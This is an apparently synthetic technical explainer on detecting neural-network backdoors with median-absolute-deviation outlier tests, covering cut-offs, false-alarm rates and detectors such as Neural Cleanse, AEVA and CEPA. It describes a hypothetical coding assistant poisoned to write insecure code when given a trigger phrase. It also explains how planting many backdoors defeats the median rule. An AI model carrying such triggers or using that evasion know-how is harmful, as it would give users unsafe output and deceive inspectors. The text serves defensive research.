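# Finding backdoors in neural networks with outlier tests: the median absolute deviation rule, its cut-offs and its false alarms

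## Backdoors, component scores and the median rule

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The network behaves normally on all other inputs, so the usual accuracy tests can miss the backdoor. The attacker may be an employee of the company that trained the model, or a stranger who alters a public model and posts the copy as an improvement. Some backdoor detectors use outlier tests, which are statistical rules for spotting a value that does not fit with the rest. These detectors give each part of the network a number and flag the part whose number is far from the others. Researchers disagree about how far the number must be and what an outlier proves about the model.

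Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), planted a typical backdoor in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They stamped a white square, 4 by 4 pixels, in the bottom right corner of some training images and relabelled every stamped image as the same digit, called the target class. The digit an image really shows is its source class. The trained network assigned 99.9 per cent of stamped test images to the target class. It classified 98.5 per cent of unstamped images correctly, against 98.9 per cent for a network trained on untouched data, a gap that would hardly raise suspicion. The white square works on nearly any image, whereas an ordinary adversarial example is a change computed for one image that does not work on others.

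In a language model, the trigger can be a word or a phrase. Suppose a company trains a coding assistant on ordinary programming requests paired with good answers, and someone slips in a few hundred requests that contain the words "for the harbour project", each paired with code that has a security hole. The finished assistant could write sound code for almost everyone but unsafe code for anyone who typed the phrase. Because the assistant has no short list of possible answers to check one by one, a detector may have to score parts of the network instead, such as its attention heads, which determine how strongly each earlier word influences the processing of the current one.

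### Looking for the odd one out

An inspector who receives a suspect model does not know the trigger, and trying every candidate is impractical. A 4-by-4 square of black or white pixels has 65,536 possible patterns, and it fits in 625 positions on a 28-by-28 digit image. The detectors instead divide the network into components of one kind, compute the same measure for each, called the component score, and look for a component whose score is an outlier.

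For an image classifier, the components are usually the output classes. A common score for a class is the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier assign images from all the other classes to it. Searching for that change by optimisation is called trigger inversion. If someone has planted a 16-pixel trigger for the digit 4, changing 16 pixels or fewer is enough to make the classifier label any digit as a 4. Without a trigger, the search has to alter much more of the image before the classifier mislabels a 7 or a 2. The trigger's target class should therefore have an unusually small score.

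Other detectors score pairs of classes, which helps when a backdoor affects images from only one source class. Still others score the network's neurons, its channels (groups of neurons that respond to the same feature at different places in an image), its attention heads or the weights of whole layers. These scores measure different things, and a suspicious score may be large, whereas a suspicious trigger size is small. All these detectors then identify the outliers in a list of scores, most of which presumably belong to harmless classes or components.

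A fixed limit on the raw score, though simpler, would not carry over from one model to another. The triggers that Wang and colleagues recovered measured 12 on the small digit images and 171 on portraits of 224 by 224 pixels. A limit that suited the portraits would probably flag every class of the digit recogniser. The scores of the other components in the same model can set the scale instead, provided that most of those components are harmless.

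### The median, the MAD and the anomaly index

The mean and standard deviation of the scores are a flawed scale for detecting outliers, because an outlier pulls the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation. Leys, Ley and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting outliers*, found that researchers still commonly marked off outliers at three standard deviations from the mean, and recommended a rule that uses medians instead.

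The median of a list is its middle value after sorting, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length. The median absolute deviation, or MAD, takes a median twice. Subtract the median from each score, drop the minus signs, and find the median of the resulting distances:

MAD = median of |score − median of all scores|

Half of the scores lie within one MAD of the median. The anomaly index of a component then expresses its distance from the median in rescaled MADs:

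anomaly index = |score − median| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

The rule flags a component when its anomaly index exceeds a chosen cut-off. In *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993) call the same quantity the "modified Z-score". They write it as 0.6745 × (score − median) ÷ MAD and keep the sign. The sign matters when the scores are trigger sizes, because only an unusually small trigger is suspicious and a backdoor detector must ignore high outliers.

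Gauss had the idea of the MAD as early as 1816, but its modern use began with the statistician Frank Hampel. In its documentation, the statistical software maker SAS credits the MAD to Hampel's *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974), a study of how strongly individual observations affect an estimate. Hampel (1973) had described the same quantity in *Robust Estimation* as the "median deviation", the precise counterpart of the median among measures of spread.

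The constant 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable with a standard deviation. Take a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation σ. Its median is its centre, and its MAD is the distance within which half of all values fall. The remaining half splits evenly between the two tails, a quarter on each side. Three quarters of all values therefore lie below the point one MAD above the centre, and on a normal curve that point is 0.6745 standard deviations out. So:

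MAD = 0.6745 × σ, and σ = MAD ÷ 0.6745 = 1.4826 × MAD

An anomaly index of 3 means about the same as "three standard deviations from the mean" if the scores are normally distributed, but not if they are skewed.

Some papers leave out the constant, which changes what a cut-off means. *A note on detecting statistical outliers in psychophysical data* (Jones, 2019) divides by the plain MAD. A cut-off of 3 plain MADs corresponds to an anomaly index of 2.02, so comparing two detectors requires checking which version each one uses.

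### A worked example

Suppose trigger inversion on a ten-digit classifier yields trigger sizes of 16, 52, 58, 61, 63, 64, 66, 69, 71 and 75. The two middle values are 63 and 64, so the median is 63.5. The sorted distances from the median are 0.5, 0.5, 2.5, 2.5, 5.5, 5.5, 7.5, 11.5, 11.5 and 47.5, and their median, the MAD, is 5.5. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives 8.15. The table compares the anomaly index with the ordinary measure, the distance from the mean (59.5) in standard deviations (15.8).

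| Trigger size | Distance from median | Anomaly index | Standard deviations from mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 47.5 | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| 52 | 11.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 58 | 5.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 61 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 63 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 64 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 66 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 69 | 5.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 71 | 7.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 75 | 11.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

By the median rule the class with trigger size 16 is a plain outlier, and no other class comes near any usual cut-off. By the mean and standard deviation it lies only 2.8 deviations out, and a cut-off of 3 misses it. (The figure is 2.6 if one divides by nine instead of ten in computing the standard deviation, as Iglewicz and Hoaglin do.)

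Statisticians call it masking when outliers inflate the measure of spread and so conceal themselves or one another. The outlier here is masked because it raises the standard deviation of the scores from 7.0 to 16.6, again with the smaller divisor. It raises the MAD only from 5 to 5.5. A more extreme outlier would not help the older rule much. If the trigger size were 0, the smallest possible, the score would still lie only 2.7 standard deviations from the mean with the same divisor, while its anomaly index would rise to 7.8. Iglewicz and Hoaglin point out that among ten values no score can lie more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, so a cut-off of 3 can never flag an outlier.

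The course slides *Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw, 2019) work through a similar case with the logarithms of ten incomes. One income far exceeds the rest, yet it lies only 2.8 standard deviations from the mean. Its distance from the median is 31 in units of the rescaled interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the data) and about 24 using the MAD. The income is an outlier by both robust measures, and a difference of about a quarter between them is unsurprising with ten observations.

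### What the MAD tolerates and what it costs

The breakdown point of an estimate is the share of the data that one can replace with arbitrary values before the estimate becomes useless. It is zero for the mean and the standard deviation, because a single extreme value can shift either of them arbitrarily far. For the median and the MAD it is about 50 per cent. No sensible measure of centre or spread can do better, because once more than half the data are bad, one cannot tell from the data alone which values are good. By Iglewicz and Hoaglin's count, the median of ten scores withstands four arbitrary values but fails at five.

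Suppose an attacker plants backdoors for four of the ten classes in the earlier example, so that the values 16, 52, 58 and 61 all become 16. The median stays at 63.5, the MAD rises to 9.5, and each of the four classes gets an anomaly index of 3.4, well below the earlier 5.8 but still above a cut-off of 3. If a fifth class, the one at 63, also drops to 16, the median falls to 40 and the MAD rises to 24. The anomaly index of all five planted classes then falls to 0.7, and the rule flags nothing. Wang and colleagues state that their method assumes most classes are free of backdoors. They consider this assumption safe because an attacker who plants many backdoors risks discovery.

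The breakdown point is the fraction of outliers needed to make the MAD arbitrarily large, but the four-class case shows that outliers can weaken the rule well below that fraction. A measure of spread can also fail by shrinking to zero, which Rousseeuw calls implosion. If more than half of the scores are identical, the MAD is zero and the anomaly index is undefined. This could happen with scores that are counts, or that an algorithm rounds or clips.

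The MAD tolerates outliers but is less precise than the standard deviation on normal data without them. Its efficiency on such data is 37 per cent in Rousseeuw's table, so it needs about 2.7 times as many observations as the standard deviation to estimate the spread equally well. Iglewicz and Hoaglin give a similar figure, 35 per cent, for samples of 20. But when one of the 20 observations comes from a distribution ten times as wide, they show that the MAD has an efficiency of 41 per cent and the standard deviation only 11 per cent.

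The MAD's low efficiency matters most when there are few components. For a spread estimated from ten normally distributed scores, the large-sample formulas give a typical error of more than a third of the true value with the MAD and less than a quarter with the standard deviation. If the MAD is too small, every anomaly index in the model is too large, and a harmless class may cross the cut-off. In Jones's simulations of a perception experiment, when there were few or no real outliers, the MAD rule gave more false alarms with samples of eight than with larger samples.

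In 1993 Rousseeuw and Christophe Croux proposed two better alternatives to the MAD, called Sn and Qn. Both are calculated from the distances between pairs of scores and need no central value. Qn keeps the MAD's 50 per cent breakdown point and has an efficiency of 82 per cent. Sn did best overall among the eight methods that Jones compared, but it gave only slightly fewer false alarms than the MAD.

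### The customary cut-offs

Four cut-offs recur in the statistical literature: 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5. Leys and colleagues list the first three and recommend 2.5. Higher cut-offs flag fewer points as outliers. Jones gives the same range, from a liberal 2 to a conservative 3, for the older rule based on the mean and standard deviation. Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggest 3.5.

| Cut-off | Source | Share of normal values farther out, both sides together |
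|---|---|---|
| 2 | Leys and colleagues | 4.6% |
| 2.5 | Leys and colleagues | 1.2% |
| 3 | Leys and colleagues | 0.27% |
| 3.5 | Iglewicz and Hoaglin | 0.05% |

The percentages hold for a normal distribution whose centre and spread are known exactly. They are half as large for a detector that flags outliers on only one side. Raising the cut-off from 2 to 3.5 reduces the expected share of harmless scores flagged by a factor of about a hundred.

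Only the 3.5 cut-off comes with its own calculation. Iglewicz and Hoaglin generated 10,000 sets of random normal numbers for each of several sample sizes and found the cut-offs that produced given proportions of flags. For a proportion of 10 per cent, the cut-off was 3.41 with ten numbers and 3.22 with forty. For 5 per cent, it was 4.19 and 3.60. These percentages make sense only as proportions of samples with at least one flag, although the text describes them as proportions of observations, because 10 per cent of single normal values already lie more than 1.64 standard deviations from the mean. On that reading, a cut-off near 3.5 flags at least one score in almost one in ten sets of ten normal scores. If the centre and spread were known, it would do so in fewer than one in a hundred. The rate is higher because both have to be estimated from only ten numbers.

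Iglewicz and Hoaglin could accept that rate because they offered the 3.5 cut-off as a guide for labelling, which marks values for a closer look. In their view, a loose rule is good enough for labelling, but formal identification, which justifies discarding a value, needs a formal and conservative rule. A backdoor detector that rejects a model because of a single flag is using the rule for more than labelling.

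### Two kinds of false alarm

The percentages in the table of cut-offs apply to single scores, but a model's owner wants to know whether the whole model is backdoored. A component false alarm occurs when the rule flags a harmless component. A model false alarm occurs when the detector declares a clean model backdoored because at least one of its components crossed the cut-off. A false alarm rate that looks negligible for each component can therefore be substantial for the model.

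Iglewicz and Hoaglin calculate the chance of a value of 3 or more on a standard normal curve, counting the upper side only. For a single observation it is 0.00135, about one in 740. For the largest of 40 independent observations it is 1 − (1 − 0.00135)⁴⁰, or 5.3 per cent, and for the largest of 100 it is 12.6 per cent. A score of 3 is therefore much less remarkable as the highest of 100 scores than as the only one.

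Component false alarms also occur in models that have a backdoor. A detector that flags the target class along with three harmless classes has classified the model correctly but made three component false alarms. A few of these are acceptable if the user deletes the flagged neurons and keeps the network, provided it works as well without them. A user who sends back every flagged model needs a low rate of model false alarms, which for a network with a thousand classes requires a far lower rate for each component.

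## The case for a fixed cut-off: Neural Cleanse and its successors

Someone who acquires a neural network typically has little besides the network and a small set of correctly labelled images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the buyer of a model often has no right to see its training data, and that an old system's data may be lost. The median rule with a fixed cut-off suits this user well. It needs no second model for comparison and tolerates a few extra backdoors. The cut-off is the only number to choose, and it can stay the same whether the model has ten classes or thousands.

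When the scores come from trigger inversion, the user can also check an alarm. The detector flags a class and produces a trigger for it, which the user can stamp on test images to see whether the network assigns them to that class. If it does, the user can retrain the network to ignore the trigger. Supporters of a fixed cut-off can therefore accept some false alarms, provided that acting on one takes little effort.

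### One inverted trigger for each class

Most of these arguments go back to Neural Cleanse, the detector that Wang and colleagues built in 2019. It rests on an inequality about the smallest change that makes a network assign every image to a given class:

smallest change for the target class ≤ size of the planted trigger ≪ smallest change for any other class

The left half follows from the definition of a backdoor, but the right half is an assumption. It holds if the attacker keeps the trigger small to avoid notice and no harmless class is easy to reach.

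To search for the smallest change, Neural Cleanse describes a trigger by a mask and a pattern. The pattern gives a colour for each position in the image, and the mask gives a number m between 0 and 1 that determines how much of this colour shows:

altered pixel = (1 − m) × original pixel + m × pattern pixel

The pattern replaces the image where m is 1 and leaves it unchanged where m is 0. If m is 0.5, a white pattern (brightness 1) changes a pixel's brightness from 0.2 to 0.6. The white square from the digit example has a mask of 1 at sixteen positions and 0 everywhere else. The search needs fractional values because it improves the mask in many small steps.

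For a class t, the search then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

classification error towards t + λ × sum of all mask values

The error term (the cross-entropy) falls as the network assigns a higher probability to t for the altered images. The sum of the mask values is the trigger size, and the weight λ sets how heavily a larger trigger is penalised. Without this penalty the search could cover the whole image, but too heavy a penalty would shrink the trigger until it no longer worked. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the trigger sends more than 99 per cent of the clean images to t. This also makes trigger sizes comparable across classes, because each is measured at the same success rate.

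Neural Cleanse runs the search once for every class and computes the anomaly index of each trigger size. It flags a class if the index exceeds 2 and the trigger is smaller than the median. Wang and colleagues justify the cut-off by interpreting an index above 2 as a more than 95 per cent probability that the class is an outlier.

They acknowledge that trigger sizes cannot be negative and do not spread evenly around their median, but maintain that the MAD also works on asymmetric distributions, citing Rousseeuw and Croux's 1993 paper. That paper is an odd source for the claim, since Rousseeuw and Croux proposed Sn and Qn partly because the MAD is designed for symmetric distributions.

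### A traffic-sign model, step by step

The code released with Neural Cleanse includes a backdoored network that recognises 43 kinds of traffic sign. The outlier script prints a median trigger size of 64.47, a MAD of 13.24 and an anomaly index of 3.65, and it flags only class 33, whose trigger size is 16.12. The index follows from the other three numbers:

(64.47 − 16.12) ÷ 13.24 = 3.65

The script multiplies the MAD by 1.4826, the constant in the anomaly index formula, before printing it, so the plain MAD is 8.93. The printed values confirm this. Both printed sizes are whole multiples of 1/255, as expected if the masks come from 8-bit image files. With an odd number of classes, the plain MAD must also be such a multiple. The printed 13.238736 is not, but dividing it by 1.4826 gives 2,277/255 to within rounding error. A reader who applied the constant again would wrongly get an index of 2.46.

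For this network, a cut-off of 2 flags any class with a trigger size below 38.0. Class 33 would also be flagged at a cut-off of 3, where the limit is 24.7, and at 3.5, where it is 18.1. At 4 the limit is 11.5, and the test would miss the backdoor. Even a trigger of size zero would have an index of only 4.87, because the median is 4.87 rescaled MADs above zero. A detector that looks for unusually small scores therefore has limited room to raise its cut-off, however obvious the backdoor is.

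### Six backdoored models and their clean counterparts

Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on six backdoored models. They trained four themselves, on digits, traffic signs and two collections of faces, using a white square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. The other two, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, are face recognition models from another group's earlier study of an attack that doesn't need the original training data. That group designed each trigger to strongly activate particular neurons, then strengthened the link from those neurons to the target class.

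| Backdoored model | Classes | Planted trigger size | Recovered trigger size | Harmless classes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 0 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 0 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 23 |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 1 |
| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0 |

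In all six models the target class had an anomaly index above 3, and in their clean counterparts no class reached 2. The recovered triggers set off the same backdoors as the planted ones but were smaller. In the four models with white squares they appeared in the same corner as the planted triggers, while in the two Trojan models they looked different and appeared elsewhere in the image. These differences do not matter for detection, which needs only a small trigger for the target class.

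The main experiments searched with training images, which a buyer may not have. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with half of the test images. The backdoored models again scored above 3 and the clean ones below 2, which supports the claim that the method needs no training data, at least for detection.

The six pairs include only five different clean models, because the two Trojan models started from the same clean network. A detector that wrongly flagged one clean model in three would still have a 13 per cent chance of flagging none of the five. The result is encouraging, but it cannot establish that the method rarely flags clean models.

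A full search of every class takes 5.2 hours on the YouTube Face model, at 14.6 seconds per class, and up to 17 days on the Trojan models. To save time on such models, Wang and colleagues pause the search after a few steps, when the ranking of the classes by trigger size is already fairly stable. They then complete it only for the 100 classes with the smallest triggers and for another 100 chosen at random, which they use to estimate the normal spread. On YouTube Face this cut the time to 1.3 hours and barely changed the anomaly index of the target class, from 3.91 to 3.92.

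### The wrongly flagged classes

Neural Cleanse flagged 24 harmless classes in the six backdoored models, 23 of them in YouTube Face. With the shortcut, the number for YouTube Face fell to nine. The index of the target class barely changed, so the most likely reason for the drop is that Neural Cleanse never fully examined some of the other 14 classes. The Trojan models were also tested with the shortcut, so a single wrong flag among 2,622 classes is weaker evidence of a low false-alarm rate than it seems.

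None of these component false alarms changed a verdict, because the models did contain backdoors. Wang and colleagues argue that the flags are not a practical problem, because the flagged classes are more vulnerable than the others and users benefit from the warning. Whether such classes count as errors is disputed.

Neural Cleanse also argues that a user can patch all the flagged classes without harm. To patch a class, the user stamps its recovered trigger on a fifth of a small training sample, keeps the correct labels and trains the network on the sample for one more pass. Across the six models, this reduced the success rate of the planted triggers from at least 97 per cent to at most 6.7 per cent. The largest loss of accuracy was 3.6 percentage points, on traffic signs. Patching the wrongly flagged classes in YouTube Face and Trojan Square reduced accuracy by less than one point.

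This is a good answer for a user who can retrain the model, but it doesn't help one who can only accept or reject it. The repair was also tested with a tenth of the original training data (all of it for PubFig, which has few images), while the detector does not need any of that data.

The number 23 is also close to what chance would produce. On a normal curve, 2.3 per cent of values lie more than two standard deviations below the centre, which would be 29 of the 1,282 harmless classes in YouTube Face. It is more surprising that none of the 1,283 classes in the clean version of the model crossed the cut-off. Its trigger sizes cannot have followed a normal curve at the small end, and the same cut-off evidently flags very different shares of harmless classes in two models of the same design.

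### How many backdoors the rule withstands

Wang and colleagues tested how many outliers the rule tolerates by planting several backdoors in one model, each with its own trigger and target class. In the traffic-sign model, detection became very difficult once more than eight of the 43 classes (19 per cent) were targeted. In the other models, the method coped with backdoors targeting up to three of ten digits, 375 of the 1,283 people in YouTube Face (29 per cent) and 24 of the 65 in PubFig (37 per cent). The rule therefore tolerates several outliers, but the limit is closer to a quarter of the classes than to the theoretical limit of half.

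The outlier test failed, but trigger inversion still recovered a working trigger for every target class. In the traffic-sign model, these triggers were all smaller than those of the harmless classes. Wang and colleagues suggest that a cautious user could inspect the triggers by eye or patch every class. When they planted a backdoor for all 43 traffic signs and patched them all, the average success rate of the triggers fell to 2.8 per cent.

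These experiments weaken the assumption that an attacker would not risk planting many backdoors. The digit, traffic-sign and PubFig models could hold a trigger for every class without losing accuracy, and beyond a certain number, each additional backdoor made the outlier test less likely to raise an alarm. An attacker who knows that the user relies on this test therefore has a reason to plant more backdoors.

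Several triggers for the same class are a milder problem. Wang and colleagues used nine white squares at different places in the traffic-sign images as triggers for one class. A single run found and patched only one trigger, but three rounds of detection and patching brought the success rate of all nine below 5 per cent.

### The same rule with other scores

Later researchers mostly kept the median rule and changed the score, partly because trigger sizes depend on the search as well as on the network. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022) gives an example from a normally trained network. Neural Cleanse had to change about 27,000 pixels to get 28 per cent of loggerhead turtle images misclassified as the chosen class. A better search reached 70 per cent with 822 pixels, in less than half the time. If a better search shrank all the triggers by the same proportion,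 every anomaly index would stay the same, but it may shrink some triggers more than others.

*NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019) uses explanation maps instead of trigger inversion. It computes a map for each class, showing how strongly each pixel of an ordinary image pushes the network towards that class. If the class is the target of a backdoor, the pixels where the trigger would sit tend to stand out even though the trigger is absent. The map should then highlight few pixels, close together and in the same place from one image to the next. *NeuronInspect* measures these three properties and adds them into a single score, which should be unusually low for the target class. It again uses a cut-off of 2, but flags only low outliers.

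NeuronInspect was about ten times faster than Neural Cleanse, taking 54 seconds for a traffic-sign model against 557. It also worked better on large triggers, which are a known weakness of trigger inversion because a large planted trigger no longer looks small beside those of the harmless classes. Huang and colleagues compared the two detectors on 20 backdoored traffic-sign models with triggers from 6 by 6 to 14 by 14 pixels. NeuronInspect flagged only the target class in all 20, with an index between 3.0 and 4.0. Neural Cleanse found the target class in 13. In another two it flagged only harmless classes, so it correctly identified the models as backdoored but got the target class wrong.

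NeuronInspect's speed comes with extra settings. It weights the three properties, and Huang and colleagues used different weights for digits and for traffic signs. For one traffic-sign model, the combined score gave the target class an index of 4.0. The measure of whether the map stays in place gave 2.9 on its own but also flagged two harmless classes, and each of the other two measures missed the backdoor. So although the cut-off is the outlier test's only setting, the detector as a whole has others. So does Neural Cleanse, whose search has a learning rate, a batch size and a starting value for λ, and users of the released code have had poor results with the wrong configuration.

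Users of an online service cannot compute explanation maps, because these require access to the network's weights. *AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021) presents a detector for someone who can only submit images and see the predicted class. The detector starts from an image near the border between two classes, submits many slightly altered copies and records which ones cross the border. It uses the results to estimate which pixels to change to move the image into a given class. The necessary changes are spread over the image if the class is harmless, but if the class is a backdoor's target, they tend to concentrate where the trigger would be, which gives the map of changes a high peak.

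AEVA takes the highest peak from several images, because some images are easy to push into another class anyway. In a trial on small colour photographs, 47 per cent of the peaks for a target class were no higher than those of harmless classes. With six images, the chance that all the peaks stay in the harmless range is 0.47⁶, or about 1 per cent, if the images are independent. AEVA then adds up the highest peaks over all source classes and applies the median rule to the totals.

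Guo and colleagues set the cut-off at 4 instead of 2, after trying it on a separate set of clean and backdoored models. They counted a detection as successful only if the detector flagged the target class and no other, and it succeeded on 92 to 97 per cent of the backdoored models, depending on the dataset. Like Neural Cleanse, it was limited in how many backdoors it could handle. With ten classes, it worked well only when there were fewer than three target classes, and Guo and colleagues attribute the failures beyond that to the median rule.

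The mask-and-pattern formula also limits Neural Cleanse because it describes only triggers that cover or blend with part of the image. An attacker can instead warp the whole image slightly or add a faint chessboard pattern to it. CEPA, the detector of Li and colleagues, assumes that the trigger causes much the same shift in the network's internal activity each time, however it alters the image, because the network could not otherwise have learned to recognise the trigger.

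For each class t, CEPA looks for a separate small change to every image, together with one shared internal shift, and minimises the average of

−log(probability of class t) + λ × (distance between the image's own internal shift and the shared one)²

For a backdoor's target class, the internal shifts should agree closely and the shared shift should be large. CEPA therefore measures the length of the shared shift and the spread of the individual shifts divided by that length. It can compute both scores at several layers. On a ten-class network with an ordinary patch trigger, the target class's shift length had an anomaly index of 27.5 at layer 5. With the chessboard trigger, the index was 7.5 at layer 5 but only 0.2 at layer 13, so a user who checked only layer 13 would have missed the backdoor.

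Li and colleagues call 2 the traditional threshold and suggest raising an alarm if any score reaches it. They also offer p-values as an alternative to the MAD. CEPA is evidence that the fixed cut-off was still in use in May 2024, five years after Neural Cleanse, but it doesn't show whether detectors from 2025 and 2026 use it.

### False alarms on clean models

Only one of the four detectors comes with a usable rate of model false alarms.

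| Detector | Component score | Cut-off | Clean models tested | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Size of the inverted trigger | 2, low side | 5 | 0 |
| NeuronInspect | Three properties of the explanation map | 2, low side | 2 | 0 |
| AEVA | Sum of the highest peaks | 4 | 720 | 19 |
| CEPA | Length and consistency of the shared shift | 2 | 2 | None reported, but one index of 2.02 |

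NeuronInspect's two clean models had indices of 1.77 and 1.34, the first not far below the cut-off. CEPA's clean ten-class model reached 2.02 on one of the two scores at layer 13. Li and colleagues call this "borderline" and report no false positives, since no class stands out clearly in their charts. Under the rule they suggest, however, an index of 2.02 at any layer is an alarm. Testing two scores at two layers gives a clean model four chances to cross the cut-off, which is not adjusted for this.

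AEVA wrongly flagged 4.6 per cent of 240 clean models with ten classes, 2.5 per cent of 240 with a hundred classes and 0.8 per cent of 240 with two hundred. The rate fell as the number of classes rose, although more classes mean more chances of a false alarm. The MAD is least reliable when there are few scores, and AEVA's rate with ten classes is close to the 5 per cent that Iglewicz and Hoaglin found for ten normal values at a similar cut-off.

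These rates are low enough to be useful, and they support the view that a fixed cut-off can work. The rule's main attraction is that it requires no models for comparison, but Guo and colleagues needed clean and backdoored models to choose the cut-off. The developer of a detector has to do this only once, and each user then needs only the suspect model, as long as it resembles the models that the developer tried.

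A cut-off chosen for one score does not transfer to another. With AEVA's cut-off of 4, Neural Cleanse would miss the backdoors in the YouTube Face model, whose target class has an index of 3.9, and in the released traffic-sign model, where the index is 3.65.

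## The case for fitting the clean distribution and testing the largest score

A cut-off of 2 may suit Neural Cleanse and a cut-off of 4 may suit AEVA, but the median rule doesn't predict either number. The median and the MAD measure the centre and width of the scores, while the risk of a false alarm depends on the tail. Some researchers therefore derive the cut-off from the scores of the model under inspection. They estimate the clean distribution, which the scores would follow if there were no backdoor, and use it to calculate how large the largest score would be by chance, given the number of scores.

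### The p-value of the largest score

Suppose a detector computes N scores, of which only high ones are suspicious. Let G(r) be the probability that a clean score is no higher than r. If the scores are independent, all N of them stay at or below r with probability G(r)^N. The p-value of the largest score, r_max, is the probability that N clean scores would have a maximum at least that high:

p = 1 − G(r_max)^N

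The detector flags the model as backdoored if p is below a significance level, usually 0.05. If G is correct and the scores are independent, a level of 0.05 produces a model false alarm for 5 per cent of clean models, however many components they have.

To raise an alarm, the largest of ten scores must lie in the top 0.5 per cent of the clean distribution, and the largest of 90 must lie in the top 0.06 per cent. The same reasoning applied to a normal curve gives a cut-off that grows with the number of tests, whereas Neural Cleanse uses a cut-off of 2 for both ten classes and 2,622. The user still has to choose one number, but that number is now the share of clean models they are willing to reject.

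### One trigger for each pair of classes

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, built a detector around this p-value. It is designed to catch faint triggers that an attacker adds to an image's pixel values, including triggers meant for a single source class. For every ordered pair of classes (s, t), the detector searches for one pattern that makes the network assign at least 80 per cent of the clean images from class s to class t. The search starts from a blank pattern, changes it in small steps that raise the probability of t, and stops as soon as the pattern meets this threshold. A model with K classes has K(K − 1) ordered pairs, so ten classes give 90 scores.

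The size of a pattern is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, and the component score is the reciprocal:

r = 1 ÷ size of the pattern

Taking the reciprocal of a trigger's size turns an unusually small trigger into an unusually large score. It also removes the median rule's upper limit on a small trigger's anomaly index.

In an experiment with 25 backdoored classifiers, the search found patterns with an average size of 0.10 for the backdoored pair and 1.24 for the harmless pairs, which correspond to scores of about 10 and 0.8. The planted trigger had a size of 1.2, almost as large as the average pattern for a harmless pair, but the networks also responded to a much fainter version of it.

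Xiang and colleagues model the clean distribution as a Gamma distribution, a right-skewed curve for positive numbers with a shape parameter and a scale parameter. The p-value is then 1 − G(r_max)^(K(K − 1)).

### Setting aside the largest scores

The fit must exclude a backdoor's own scores, because they would stretch the tail and make themselves look normal. Xiang and colleagues assume that a backdoor has a single target class, so at most K − 1 pairs can belong to it. Several of these pairs may well have high scores even if the attacker poisoned images from only one source class. The researchers found that such a trigger often works on other classes too, which they call collateral damage. They therefore set aside the K − 1 largest scores and fit the curve to the rest, which leaves 81 of the 90 scores in a ten-class model. When they fitted the curve to all 90 scores instead, the detection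 rate fell from at least 92 per cent to between 44 and 52 per cent, depending on the type of backdoor.

In a clean model, the largest scores are ordinary clean scores, and removing them creates the opposite problem. A curve fitted to the remaining scores as if they were a complete sample has too thin a tail. Suppose the clean scores follow an exponential distribution, and a detector drops the top nine of 90 and fits an exponential curve to the other 81. At a significance level of 0.05, it would flag about 29 per cent of clean models.

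The remedy is a conditional fit. Let r_min be the smallest of the scores set aside, and let g be the density of the Gamma curve. The detector chooses the shape and scale that maximise the product, over the 81 remaining scores, of

g(score) ÷ G(r_min)

The fit uses only scores below r_min, and the division corrects for this. The fitted curve can then extend beyond r_min as far as the shape of the lower scores implies.

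The related detector in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) avoids the problem in another way. For each of the K classes, it leaves out all pairs with that target class, fits the distribution to the remaining scores, and computes a p-value for the largest score left out. It then tests whether the smallest of the K p-values is smaller than chance would explain. Because pairs are left out by class and not by score, the remaining scores of a clean model are a fair sample.

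### Classes that the model already confuses

A harmless pair of classes can have a small trigger because the classes look alike. If a network already mistakes 15 per cent of cats for dogs, the search needs to convert only another 65 per cent of the cat images to reach a target of 80 per cent. The pair's score will be too high, and the detector may flag the pair as a backdoor.

Xiang and colleagues correct for this with data from the search. After each step, the detector records the size of the pattern and the share of images that the network misclassifies. It then fits a cubic curve through the origin, since a blank pattern should cause no errors. The recorded points start above the origin, so the detector shifts them all to the right by the distance that gives the best fit. That distance estimates the size of the pattern that would have caused the existing confusion, and the detector adds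 it to the measured size. If the search stopped at a size of 0.9 and the shift is 0.3, the score falls from 1.11 to 0.83.

The experiments provide little evidence on whether the correction prevents false alarms, because at the usual significance level the detector flagged no clean model even without it. At a stricter level of 0.01, the correction raised the detection rate for one type of backdoor from 84 to 96 per cent. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not help when two classes are so similar that a tiny change turns one into the other, but the network rarely confuses them on ordinary images.

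### The comparison with Neural Cleanse

Xiang and colleagues compared their detector with Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained four groups of 25 classifiers each. The first group had a four-pixel trigger with automobiles as the only source class, the second had a faint chessboard trigger with the same source class, and the third had the chessboard trigger with nine source classes. The fourth group was clean. The table shows the share of models that each detector flagged, using a significance level of 0.05 for the p-value from Xiang and colleagues' detector and a cut-off of 2 for Neural Cleanse. A backdoored model counted as flagged only if the detector also named the right target class.

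| Detector | Four pixels, one source class | Chessboard, one source class | Chessboard, nine source classes | Clean models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues, five variants | 92–100% | 92% | 100% | 0% |
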